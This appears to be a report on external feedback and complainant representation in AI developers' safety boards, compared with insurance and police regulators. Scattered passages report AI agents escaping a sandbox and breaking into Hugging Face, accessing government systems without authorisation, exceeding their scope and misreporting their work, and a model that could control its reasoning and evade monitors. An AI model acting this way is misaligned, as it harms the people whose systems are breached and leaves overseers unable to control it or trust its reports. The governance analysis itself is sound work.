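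The companies' model for the planned authority is FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator whose arbitration system Egan and colleagues studied. But FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the planned authority would have no such supervisor. FINRA also gives customers a place to take disputes, while none of the tasks reported for the new authority involves hearing from people AI has harmed.

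Regulatory capture is a more natural worry here than with a single company's board, because the authority would do part of a regulator's job. AI Central argues that the leading developers' safety campaign is itself a form of capture, since new rules would impose costs that only large companies can afford. This argument is close to Stigler's original account, but it would still need the proof that Carpenter and Moss demand. Common standards might also help the public by stopping careless developers from gaining an advantage over careful ones.

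The table compares the bodies whose declared purpose includes safety or well-being. Where it says "presumably", the companies have not spelled out who pays.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | OpenAI Foundation's board | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | OpenAI | Undecided; the working group has considered candidates for chief executive |
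| Who pays | Presumably the Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | Presumably Anthropic, for time and service only | Presumably OpenAI | Presumably the companies |
| Powers | Can delay a release, with the full board | Elects and removes a majority of directors; advises | Advice only | Would set standards; enforcement undecided |
| Access to information | Briefings from OpenAI's leadership | Full terms unpublished | Depends on OpenAI | Might include incident reports |
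| Publication | OpenAI described its recommendations in 2024 | Prospectus describes its powers; trust agreement unpublished | OpenAI announced its role and members | Nothing yet |
| Members' backgrounds | AI research, technology business, the military, corporate law | Global health, national security, economics, physics | Psychology, psychiatry, technology research | Unknown |

### Who would the complainants be?

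AI has no single equivalent of the people who complained to the IPCC. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, comes closest to a general definition of affected parties. It says the company must weigh "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", a phrase that could cover nearly everybody.

The most familiar complainants are users and their families. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Other families may have suffered because of what another user did. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau says that anyone who wonders whether voluntary standards work should "go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge". A mass shooting took place in that Canadian town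 in February 2026, months after OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account without alerting the police.

Someone who confides in a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may want the developer to keep the conversation private or to involve a doctor, while the families of people killed in an attack may want it to contact the police much sooner. A single seat for "users" would hide this disagreement.

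Organisations can also be victims when AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, access systems they should not. AI Central reports that OpenAI's agents spent months probing government databases, including Australia's national healthcare system, and separately posted users' images on public websites without the company's knowledge. In the first case the government is an affected party, and so are patients if an agent reaches their records. The government can make its own complaint and has investigators to support it, but a patient may never find out that anything happened.

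Some workers lose work to AI, others have to use it, and those employed by developers may notice dangers first. Anthropic's staff other than the founders have some formal power, because they will receive shares with votes on limited matters, but a customer service worker whose employer replaces her with Claude has none. Bernanke's appointment is relevant to her because Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help Anthropic anticipate how AI affects workforces. But he can advise on employment across an economy without knowing why one company's redeployment scheme failed.

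The largest group is everyone exposed to a catastrophe. If Christiano's fears are justified, losing control of AI could kill most people, and nobody would be able to bring a complaint afterwards. The usual feedback from people already harmed cannot deal with that risk, so someone has to argue on the public's behalf beforehand, using near misses, experiments and reasoning about systems that do not yet exist.

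Directors and trustees are also among the people a catastrophe would endanger, which gives them a personal reason to take the risk seriously. Their interests may still differ from the public's, because a company that moves quickly gains revenue and prestige while people everywhere share the danger. Delay would also hurt some members of the public, such as patients who might benefit from a medicine that AI helps to discover. A complainant-side member who argued only for caution would not represent those patients.

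### Is anybody on the boards speaking for them?

OpenAI named four people to its committee in September 2024 and added Christiano in 2026. Anthropic's trust has four members. None of these nine people joined to represent injured users, bereaved families, workers, or organisations that AI agents had attacked. Even after the lawyers left, the advisory board of the Independent Police Complaints Commission (IPCC) still had two members from the complainants' side.

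Boards can also protect people without reserving seats for named groups, and several of the nine members bring relevant experience. Shah runs a charity that aims to improve health care in poorer countries. Christiano has spent much of his career on the risk of catastrophe, and he probably comes closest of the nine to speaking for the public on it. But no organisation of affected people chose him, and none can ask him to explain a decision, so in this report's terms he is an independent member rather than a representative.

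Filling such seats would probably be harder than it was for the IPCC, because the people AI affects are much more varied than those who complain about the police, and many do not know they are affected. A developer could still start with existing groups, such as families' organisations, consumer charities and unions, and change the mix as it learned which harms were common.

### Expertise and secrecy

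Developers argue for expert boards because outsiders often cannot judge whether a model is safe. National Law Review similarly argues that developers have technical knowledge regulators may lack, and that detailed rules could soon be out of date. A committee deciding whether to delay a release has to understand what a test measured and whether the model might have behaved differently because it was being tested. The OpenAI Foundation praised Christiano's "technically grounded perspective" for this reason, and said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

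Confidentiality is also a reasonable concern. A safety board may need to see weaknesses in a company's defences, or attack instructions that a model produced during testing. It may also see plans that affect the share price. This is awkward for a representative who has to report back to a union or a charity, because she may have to keep such material from the people she represents.

Lack of expertise is a weaker explanation for the absence of affected people from Anthropic's trust than from OpenAI's committee. The trust is meant to draw on AI safety among other fields, but none of its four current members made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but says it is not an AI safety body. If an economist and an astrophysicist can learn enough about AI, somebody from a consumer charity or a bereaved family presumably could too, at least for the decisions closest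 to their experience.

Affected people also have their own expertise. A board that reviews how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager could understand every test result and still not know what parents saw at home, or what happened when they tried to contact the company.

Secrecy can justify limiting what a board member sees without justifying that member's exclusion. The FDA closes parts of its committee meetings to protect trade secrets, but the committees still include consumer and patient representatives. An AI developer could show a representative its complaint figures, incident reports and plans for a new product while withholding the details of a cyberattack. Critics of self-regulation doubt that any company-run arrangement is enough. Stan reports that Bill Gates expressed this doubt about AI in September.

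King Charles hosted the launch of a set of voluntary principles for AI on 4 December 2026, and executives from several developers attended, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said there that the principles address questions that "cannot be left to technologists alone". So far, companies have acted on that idea mainly by inviting economists, lawyers, generals and executives onto their safety boards. A parent whose child came to harm could also tell a board about things that none of those people are likely to have seen.

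## What have AI developers' boards done when they disagreed?

A safety board is tested hardest when it and the company want different things. Only a few of these disagreements at AI developers have become public. To judge them, an outsider needs to know what the company asked, what the board advised, what the company did next and how much of this it disclosed. Those facts help show whether the board gave external feedback, which requires new information, freedom to criticise and an answer.

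### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Google closed the council on 4 April and said it would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

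The council never met, so it never advised Google, and the whole dispute was about its membership. Google seems to have wanted a range of political opinion, and James added to that range. The petitioners were concerned about people whom AI systems might treat unfairly, and they believed Google had given a seat to someone hostile to those people. Both sides could claim to want a fairer council. Judge Silberman had seen the same difficulty in deciding which points of view a committee must include.

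Google had at least published the names of the council's members, so its employees could object before the first meeting. Their petition was the only feedback that resulted from the council.

### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon makes Taser stun guns and body cameras, mostly for police forces. The people its products affect include anyone an officer might film or shock. Its AI Ethics Board, a group of outside experts on technology, policing and privacy, could only advise the company.

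In the spring of 2022, Axon's AI Ethics Board considered a small trial in which police would use a Taser-armed drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial, according to Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Its members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also insisted on the controls that a responsible trial would need. They were just starting to write a public report.

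On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan, which was to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by live-streaming cameras. The board had warned Axon for years against real-time, persistent surveillance. Before the announcement, members pleaded with the company to pull back, but it went ahead without the consultation it had promised them. Nine of them resigned on 6 June.

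Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned had either supported it or not voted. The resignations were about more than that vote. The nine wrote that Axon had rejected their advice before, and that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only". This time Axon had bypassed them by announcing a plan quite different from the one they had examined.

Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had argued that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety (MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). Barry Friedman, one of the nine board members who resigned, replied that Axon was at least a couple of years from having anything to offer, so it had no reason to rush. Smith also complained that the members had left before the company could hear or address their technical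 questions (Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). His complaint would be stronger if Axon had shown the board its plan for schools early enough for members to ask those questions.

Smith said that Axon was "pausing work on this project" and would talk to the groups concerned, Futurism reported. The nine saw the company stop within days, unlike most people who have resigned from advisory bodies, but they may not have been the main cause. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thanked both the board and members of the public who had protested on social media (EFF (2022)). The foundation had little reason to play down the nine's part, since one of its lawyers was among them.

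The board had also influenced Axon while its members were still serving. In 2019 the company announced that it would not put facial recognition on its body cameras. Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* describes this as the most notable case of Axon following the board's advice. Axon also withdrew a software tool that collected data from social media. The board insisted that the company's ultimate customers should be the community, not the police, so Axon set up a Community Advisory Coalition of local leaders to comment on its products.

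After the resignations, Axon formed a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that could match faces against a watch list. The old board's best-known success had lasted about six years. The board's terms did not require Axon to keep following advice it had accepted, and most of the people who might have complained had left by then.

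### OpenAI's well-being council and adult mode

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. Hours later, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by The Decoder, Altman had not warned his staff, and he suggested that the feature would increase growth and revenue. The council's eight members therefore began their work after OpenAI had publicly committed to a product on which their advice was relevant.

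All eight members warned against the adult mode. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which relies on the same investigation, reports their concerns that users could develop an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and that children would almost certainly get access to the adult mode. One member mentioned people who had killed themselves after growing attached to the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

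OpenAI carried on developing the feature, but restricted the planned product to text, leaving out erotic images, voice and video. The council's fear about children was reasonable, because at one stage the company's age check mistook about 12 per cent of under-age users for adults.

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode indefinitely, though it said the feature was still coming. It said it wanted to work on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. "Internal concerns" could include the council's warning, but the council's members are outsiders, and some of OpenAI's own staff were unhappy too. The postponement is equally consistent with the council having persuaded the company and with a faulty age check having left it little choice.

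The council's members seem to have felt free to criticise, since they unanimously opposed something the chief executive had already promised. They also knew about emotional dependence from their own research, although OpenAI's staff may have raised similar points. When OpenAI publicly explained the delay, it did not respond to the council's objections, which the public learned about from a newspaper. If OpenAI replied to the council privately, it has not published the reply.

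### OpenAI's safety committee in 2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release as well as advise. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that it dealt with the "entire swath of safety and security issues" as well as threats to humanity's existence (Fortune (2025)). The article's examples included a chatbot that damages people's mental health, so adult mode presumably fell within the committee's remit. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee discussed adult mode. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

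In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". This is the clearest public statement of the committee's role in any of that year's events, but "oversight" could mean anything from one briefing to a detailed examination of the evidence.

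OpenAI then stopped one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), published on 18 August. It restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes these as the company's own decisions and does not mention the committee. The committee might have demanded the pause, approved it, or heard about it afterwards.

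The same uncertainty surrounds the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI justified the release partly by citing tests designed to induce models to break into nearby systems instead of doing their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do this in 56 per cent of tests without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did.

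A sceptical committee member would also have had evidence to cite. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works, and Astra had more control over that reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough, but another careful reader of the same results might have asked for more time. The public can't know whether anyone on the committee did, because OpenAI didn't mention the committee in this document either.

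Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, writes that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, but does not report a vote. He adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents, and that OpenAI did not reply when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach.

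Later in September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it announced that it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). It was less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and obeying limits.

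This was a costly decision in favour of safety, and the public explanation suggests that staff made it. The committee may still have insisted on the delay and left Jain to announce it, or staff may have found the problem and stopped the release before the committee had to act. Paul Christiano joined the committee six days after Astra's release, so he had no part in approving it. He was a member when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, but his role in that decision is undisclosed, so his presence does not show whether the committee was responsible.

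Seven weeks after the delay, OpenAI published a safety report on the next version (OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026)). Outsiders can see that the company stopped one model and moved on to another, but not whether the committee disagreed with management along the way. They therefore have no fair basis for praising the committee over GPT-6.1 or blaming it for Astra.

### Meta's Oversight Board

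Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created an Oversight Board whose disagreements with the company are much easier to follow. The Board chooses a small number of cases from appeals by users who think Meta was wrong to remove a post or leave one up. Its ruling on each post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta may refuse, but Meta has to reply in public, normally within 60 days. Meta funds the Board through a trust it started with $130 million in 2019, which is meant to stop the company cutting the Board's budget after an unwelcome ruling.

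A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the two powers. In January 2023 the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta left the video up because it considered it newsworthy. In June the Board ruled that Meta had to remove the video, and recommended that it suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him, which was the more important question. Both the Board's advice and Meta's refusal were public.

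In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report the latest figures, more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations. A recommendation can count as partly adopted when Meta has carried out only the easiest part, and Meta may have planned some of the changes anyway.

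Critics point out that the Board can reach little of Meta's business. It rules on almost none of the hundreds of thousands of appeals users submit each year, and its binding decisions cover whether a post stays up, not how Meta designs its products. Meta also chose the first four co-chairs and helped them select the other early members. The Board depends on Meta for information, and in 2021 it complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave posts by politicians and celebrities extra review.

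Meta can also bypass the Oversight Board. In January 2025 the company announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. Three months later the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily and for publishing nothing about any human rights checks it had made beforehand. Axon had treated its own board in much the same way, but the Oversight Board stayed in place and kept ruling on cases under the new policies.

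Yoshino and Lemos concede that the Board is far from perfect and that moderating posts differs from governing AI. They still want AI companies to create independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. Their method would suit some complaints about chatbots, such as an appeal from a user whose account a company had closed. It would be harder to apply to the release of a model like Astra, because the release affects everyone at once and the decision depends on evidence that could help an attacker if the body published it.

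Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been called innovative but criticised for its "near-total opacity" and its trustees' one-year terms. If the trustees have ever opposed the company on safety, outsiders probably would not have heard about it.

### Which condition failed

The table shows whether each episode met the three conditions of external feedback. "Undisclosed" means that the public evidence supports neither a pass nor a failure.

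| Body | New information | Freedom to criticise | An answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | Failed: it never met | Untested | Untested |
| Axon's ethics board, 2022 | Met: it warned of harm from surveillance | Met: it voted against the trial | Failed: Axon announced a different plan without consulting it |
| OpenAI's well-being council, 2025–26 | Probably met | Met, at least in private | No public answer to its objections |
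| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Mostly met, through users' appeals, though Meta holds many of the facts | Mostly met | Met on cases and recommendations; the Board had no say before the changes of January 2025 |

In the two known cases where an advisory body objected to a developer's plan, at Axon and OpenAI, its members were willing to speak and had something useful to tell the company. The problem was how the companies responded. Both made their announcements first, which can waste good advice. Economists who model biased advice study a different danger, in which advisers hide or distort what they know.

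### Could private advice have worked out of sight?

Boards may have much more influence than these episodes suggest, because the public may never learn about advice that a company quietly accepts or a private threat to resign that works. Private advice also has advantages, since a company will show its advisers more if it trusts them not to publish, and an executive may find it easier to abandon a plan that nobody outside has heard of.

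Some evidence supports this reading. The resigning members of Axon's board wrote that they had seen "tangible evidence" of their influence in earlier years. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the company consulted many of the council's members informally before forming it, for instance on parental controls. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published shortly before the company postponed adult mode, credits the council with helping on a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact. When Christiano joined the safety committee, he wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously its other members took the risks.

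These examples are weaker evidence than they look. Parental controls and trusted contacts probably cost OpenAI little and improve its reputation, so it had reasons to want them anyway. Christiano was describing his new colleagues' attitudes, not a decision they had changed. A better test is whether a company follows advice that costs it money. Axon's decision on facial recognition passes this test, since the company publicly gave up a product that police forces might have bought. Adult mode would also pass if the council's warning caused the delay, but only OpenAI could confirm that.

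It is therefore plausible that each of these boards has changed decisions in private, and there is good evidence that one did. But outsiders can't distinguish such a board from one the company ignores, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a board for reassurance.

Companies can protect confidential information with less secrecy than this. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its safety work from within the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it publishes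 something it learned only from talking to employees, but it can disclose a refusal.

Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors are technical specialists, and none represents people ChatGPT has harmed. But under these terms the public should be able to tell that a disagreement took place, even when it cannot see all the evidence. OpenAI has disclosed less than that about its own committee.

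## What makes a seat for the affected side count?

Members from the affected side can sit on a board for years and change nothing, because they have no time to prepare, see fewer papers than other members or never get a reply to their advice. Nobody has tested remedies for this by experiment. Moss and Carpenter write in the *Conclusion* to their book on preventing regulatory capture that research on prevention is still at an early stage. The case for each remedy therefore rests mainly on argument and on how existing arrangements work.

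The chief insurance regulators of the American states set common standards through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Since 1992, the NAIC has appointed consumer representatives to speak at its meetings. In February 2026, it announced 43 representatives, 23 of them with funding to travel and take part (NAIC, 2026).

In the other arrangement, the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 required the financial regulator to keep separate panels for consumers and for practitioners, meaning the firms it regulated. Schwarcz (2014), in *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs*, classes statutory consumer panels and schemes that pay consumer groups' costs as "tripartite" programmes, because they bring a third party into dealings between regulator and industry. According to Carpenter and Moss, who edited the book containing the study, it found that consumer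 programmes have considerable potential and that the most successful forms may work best together. Schwarcz had himself been a funded representative in the American scheme.

### Who chooses the members?

A regulator that chooses its own critics can choose mild ones. The insurance association tries to prevent this through its rules, which give the choice of representatives to twelve trustees, six of them regulators and six consumer representatives (NAIC, 2024).

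The six regulators appoint the six consumer trustees, so the two groups do not share the choice equally despite their equal numbers. Applicants must also show that they can argue for consumers in a "collegial, respectful and professional manner". That is a fair requirement, but it gives the trustees a reason to turn down a blunt critic. In Britain the regulator appointed the panels' members itself, although the Treasury had to approve the appointment or dismissal of each chair.

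Outside nomination would be safer. Organisations of affected people could nominate two or three candidates for each seat. The regulator could choose among them but would have to publish its reasons if it rejected them all. The nominating groups would need to disclose their donors, because many of the FDA's patient and consumer representatives had links to groups that took drug company money.

In 2019, groups with significant insurance industry funding could not take part, according to Insurance Journal's *National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC)* (2019). Current NAIC guidance asks applicants with industry money to give details of it, and the trustees judge conflicts case by case. Disclosure allows the trustees to admit a useful charity that once took a small donation, but it works only if they are willing to refuse applicants.

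### One mixed board or two panels?

The number of seats matters mostly because of absences and working groups. The affected side needs at least two members so they can cover for each other, and enough to put one in every group that drafts advice. Beyond that, a researcher would probably help more than another seat.

Separate panels keep consumers from being outnumbered. Consumers can agree on a position and send it to the regulator without first getting the banks to agree. They can also choose their own subjects, whereas on a mixed board the majority may set the agenda.

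But two panels that never meet cannot correct each other. If the practitioners tell the regulator that a rule would cost £50 million, the consumer panel may never hear the figure, leaving the regulator's staff to notice any exaggeration themselves. Krishna and Morgan's case for opposing advisers depends on a chance of rebuttal. A regulator could keep separate panels and fix most of this problem by sending each panel's paper to the other, allowing two weeks for a reply, and holding a joint meeting when they disagree about facts.

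A mixed board suits a small complaints body better than separate panels do, because the body has fewer staff to run two panels and many of its disputes depend on what happened in particular cases. Separate panels seem better for a large financial regulator, because its rules are technical and the industry it regulates is rich.

A consumer panel may hear only about "consumer" matters. In *Regulatory Contrarians*, a study of people and offices whose job is to challenge financial regulators, McDonnell and Schwarcz (2011) note that consumer representatives have been confined to consumer protection and services. But depositors can lose money when a bank fails, so they also have an interest in how much capital it holds.

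### Time, money and research

Birny Birnbaum, for many years the most visible of the insurance representatives, complained in 2009 that the association's whole budget for consumer participation was $120,000, less than one industry lobbyist earned. PropertyCasualty360's *Consumer Rep Complains He's Outgunned by Insurers* (2009) also quotes Schwarcz, who said that most representatives had other jobs and could not do much between meetings. Much of the persuasion happens then, and lobbyists were free to take part in it.

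The scheme has grown since then, but "funded" still means help with travel rather than a wage. The draft minutes in NAIC (2026) give an example of the work this funding doesn't cover. At a meeting in Columbus, Ohio, on 11 August 2026, Lucy Culp of the charity Blood Cancer United presented a study in which researchers posed as two customers looking for health insurance and spoke to 20 sales representatives. The sellers steered healthier customers towards limited policies and often gave them misleading information, which regulators would struggle to learn from insurers.

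Culp's own charity had supported the study. A group without research money could not have brought a similar study, however badly its members were treated. At the same meeting, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner asked the representatives to research schemes in which patients pay a doctor a membership fee, and a Vermont official asked them for ideas on regulating short-term policies. The regulators clearly valued this help, but the association does not pay the representatives for their time.

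Representatives who take money from the regulator may be cautious about criticizing it. According to ThinkAdvisor's *LTCI Watch Consumer Jury* (2015), the association lets representatives decline its funding to stay financially independent. That option is mostly open to people with another income. For everyone else, the best protection is a sum fixed at the start of the term, which the regulator cannot reduce after a hostile report. This money could pay for members' time and for one researcher who takes instructions from them.

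Legislators can also hire a full-time advocate. Schwarcz uses the term "proxy advocacy" for an independent government office that argues for the public in the regulator's proceedings, as many American states set up for electricity and telephone rates in the 1970s and 1980s. Stein points out in *Perilous Proxies* that the states still use such advocates, while the federal ones created in the 1970s did not last. A professional advocate can use an actuary to respond to an insurer's actuary. But legislators can close the office, and its lawyers may know no more than the regulator about how customers live.

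### The regulator's own papers and powers

An adviser who sees only a summary depends on whoever wrote it. In *Tripartism* (1991), the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed to end that dependence. They would give a public interest group

- access to all the information the regulator has,
- a seat at the table when the regulator and a firm negotiate, and
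- the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the law in question.

The three parts support each other. A group that has the papers can see when a proposed settlement is too soft, and a seat lets it object before anyone signs. If the regulator goes ahead anyway, the group can take the firm to court. A firm that wants to capture the regulator then has to win over the group as well, so capture takes more effort and is less likely to work.

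A regulated firm may win over the group that represents the affected side. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore argued that rival groups should be able to compete for the position and replace one that had grown too friendly with the industry. They also saw that a group could be too zealous. Regulators sometimes overlook a minor breach because the firm has agreed to do more than the law demands, and a group that insisted on prosecution could wreck a bargain that benefits everyone. Part of their answer was again competition, since a more reasonable group could take over, and they expected that regular negotiation would teach groups to understand the other parties' problems.

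Competition for a seat works only if rival groups exist to fill it. When the Police Action Lawyers' Group left the IPCC's advisory board, no other association of complainants' lawyers took its place. Somebody must also decide when a guardian has failed. If the regulator decides, it may describe an effective critic as a zealot. Affected groups or a parliamentary committee would be better placed to judge.

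Most advisory boards could adopt the part about information without also adopting the power to prosecute. Complainant-side members would receive the same papers as police members on the same day, including anything police organisations had sent the regulator privately. One of the lawyers who dealt with the IPCC had objected to this kind of unequal access. Members also need some control over what is discussed. At the insurance association, the chair of the committee that hears from consumers sets the agenda after consulting one consumer trustee, and must circulate it at least 21 days before a national meeting.

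### Removal, dissent and reply

The insurance association protects its critics from dismissal better than most bodies. Removing a representative requires the votes of four of the six regulators and four of the six consumer trustees, and the representative may speak before the vote. Any three consumer trustees can block a removal. The regulators appoint only three new consumer trustees in a normal year, so even if all three voted as the regulators wanted, the regulators would still need one more consumer trustee's vote. Mick Mulvaney faced no such requirement when he dismissed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's advisers in 2018.

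The protection has gaps. The trustees may remove a representative in the "best interests" of the programme, which could mean almost anything. They also review each representative after the first year of a two-year term, and anyone who wants another term must apply again. A single term of four or five years would take away the reason to please whoever decides on renewal. But the board would lose its most experienced members, so a small board might allow one renewal and let the nominating group decide on it.

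Members who can publish a dissent do not have to resign to be heard. Nine members of Axon's ethics board gave their reasons publicly when they resigned, and the warnings of OpenAI's well-being council became public through a newspaper. A better rule would attach any minority's view, in its own words, to the board's advice. The regulator could remove personal details and real secrets, and the dissenters could state that it had done so. Some members may then write for the press instead of trying to persuade their colleagues. A 30-day delay before publication would give the regulator time to fix the problem a dissent describes, and would give members a reason to raise it privately.

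The British law of 2000 required the regulator to give a panel written reasons whenever it disagreed with the panel's view or proposal. Amendments in 2012 replaced this with a duty to consider the panels' representations and publish responses "from time to time". The older rule was stronger because it called for an answer to each disagreement, while a periodic summary can leave out the point that is hardest to answer.

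At the Columbus meeting, Bonnie Burns of California Health Advocates described an add-on to life insurance that companies market as free. Customers learn the price only when they claim, and the charge can exceed the money available for care. She asked the regulators to look into how such products work and what sellers tell people. The draft minutes record no answer from a commissioner. Another committee of the association had already surveyed the states about related products, so her question may well get attention, but a written reply would tell her who was dealing with it and by when.

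In an interview quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Longtime consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum to retire from NAIC duties*, Birnbaum said of his own experience that regulators "sort of listen". A duty to reply can oblige them to accept or reject a proposal, give a reason and set a date, as Meta must when answering its Oversight Board, though it cannot make them agree. A regulator could still write a reply with no substance, but anyone could read it and see that.

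### Objections to seats for affected people

The American insurance scheme appoints consumer representatives without relying on a single umbrella group. Its 43 representatives include individuals as well as organisations, and the list of consumer trustees in NAIC (2026) has two patients' charities, a life insurance group, a research centre and two people who represent only themselves. Regulators, including the IPCC, often say that they would gladly appoint complainants if somebody could speak for them all, but the police side of the IPCC's board had no umbrella group either.

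The objection that advocates may be unrepresentative is harder to answer. Patients with serious illnesses have well-organised charities, and health insurance took up much of the Columbus meeting. Drivers who pay slightly too much for car insurance are far more numerous but have less reason to organise. Lawyers for complainants see the cases worth bringing, which may differ from the typical complaint. Rotating some seats helps, as does advertising openly for a few people with direct experience. The most useful remedy is a survey of everybody affected, because it lets the board compare what an advocate says with what a larger group reports.

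Expertise is scarce at first, but people can acquire it. The insurance association started a scholarship in 2026 for people who are not ready to commit to two years, and the first two holders attended the August meeting. A regulator can also pay a technical adviser to explain papers to lay members.

Secrecy is a stronger reason to restrict access, and few regulators could adopt Ayres and Braithwaite's rule on information in full. A police complaints board, for example, does not need a witness's address. Members could sign the same confidentiality agreement as everybody else and see all material except defined categories, such as personal data and instructions for an attack. Someone outside management should check what staff have held back, because otherwise staff will gradually begin to treat embarrassing material as confidential.

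### Feedback that needs no seat

As soon as an investigation ended, the Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland asked complainants and officers how it had handled their case. The National Audit Office recommended the practice after its own late attempt to reach IPCC complainants produced only six interviews. Asking promptly also spares people from returning to a traumatic event they are trying to put behind them.

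A survey can provide information that files do not contain. The auditors' sample of files showed that the IPCC had kept in regular written contact with complainants in 92 per cent of the relevant cases, but it could not show whether the letters contained anything the complainants wanted to know.

A survey is less accurate when fewer people reply. If 30 per cent of the 4,141 people who appealed to the IPCC in 2007–08 had replied, the results would have been accurate to within about two percentage points. The same response rate from complainants in 100 independent investigations would give 30 replies and a margin of error of about 15 points. Both margins assume that people who reply resemble those who don't, which is doubtful because the angriest or most exhausted may throw the form away. For the most serious cases, a board would learn more by reading each reply than by averaging them.

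Outside reviewers who check a sample of cases can judge whether the investigators did the job properly, which no complainant can do. The auditors recommended this kind of review for the IPCC. A modest sample can be enough if it is random. If 5 per cent of all cases contain a serious error, reviewers who check 60 have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. That figure is of little use if the organisation under review picks the files.

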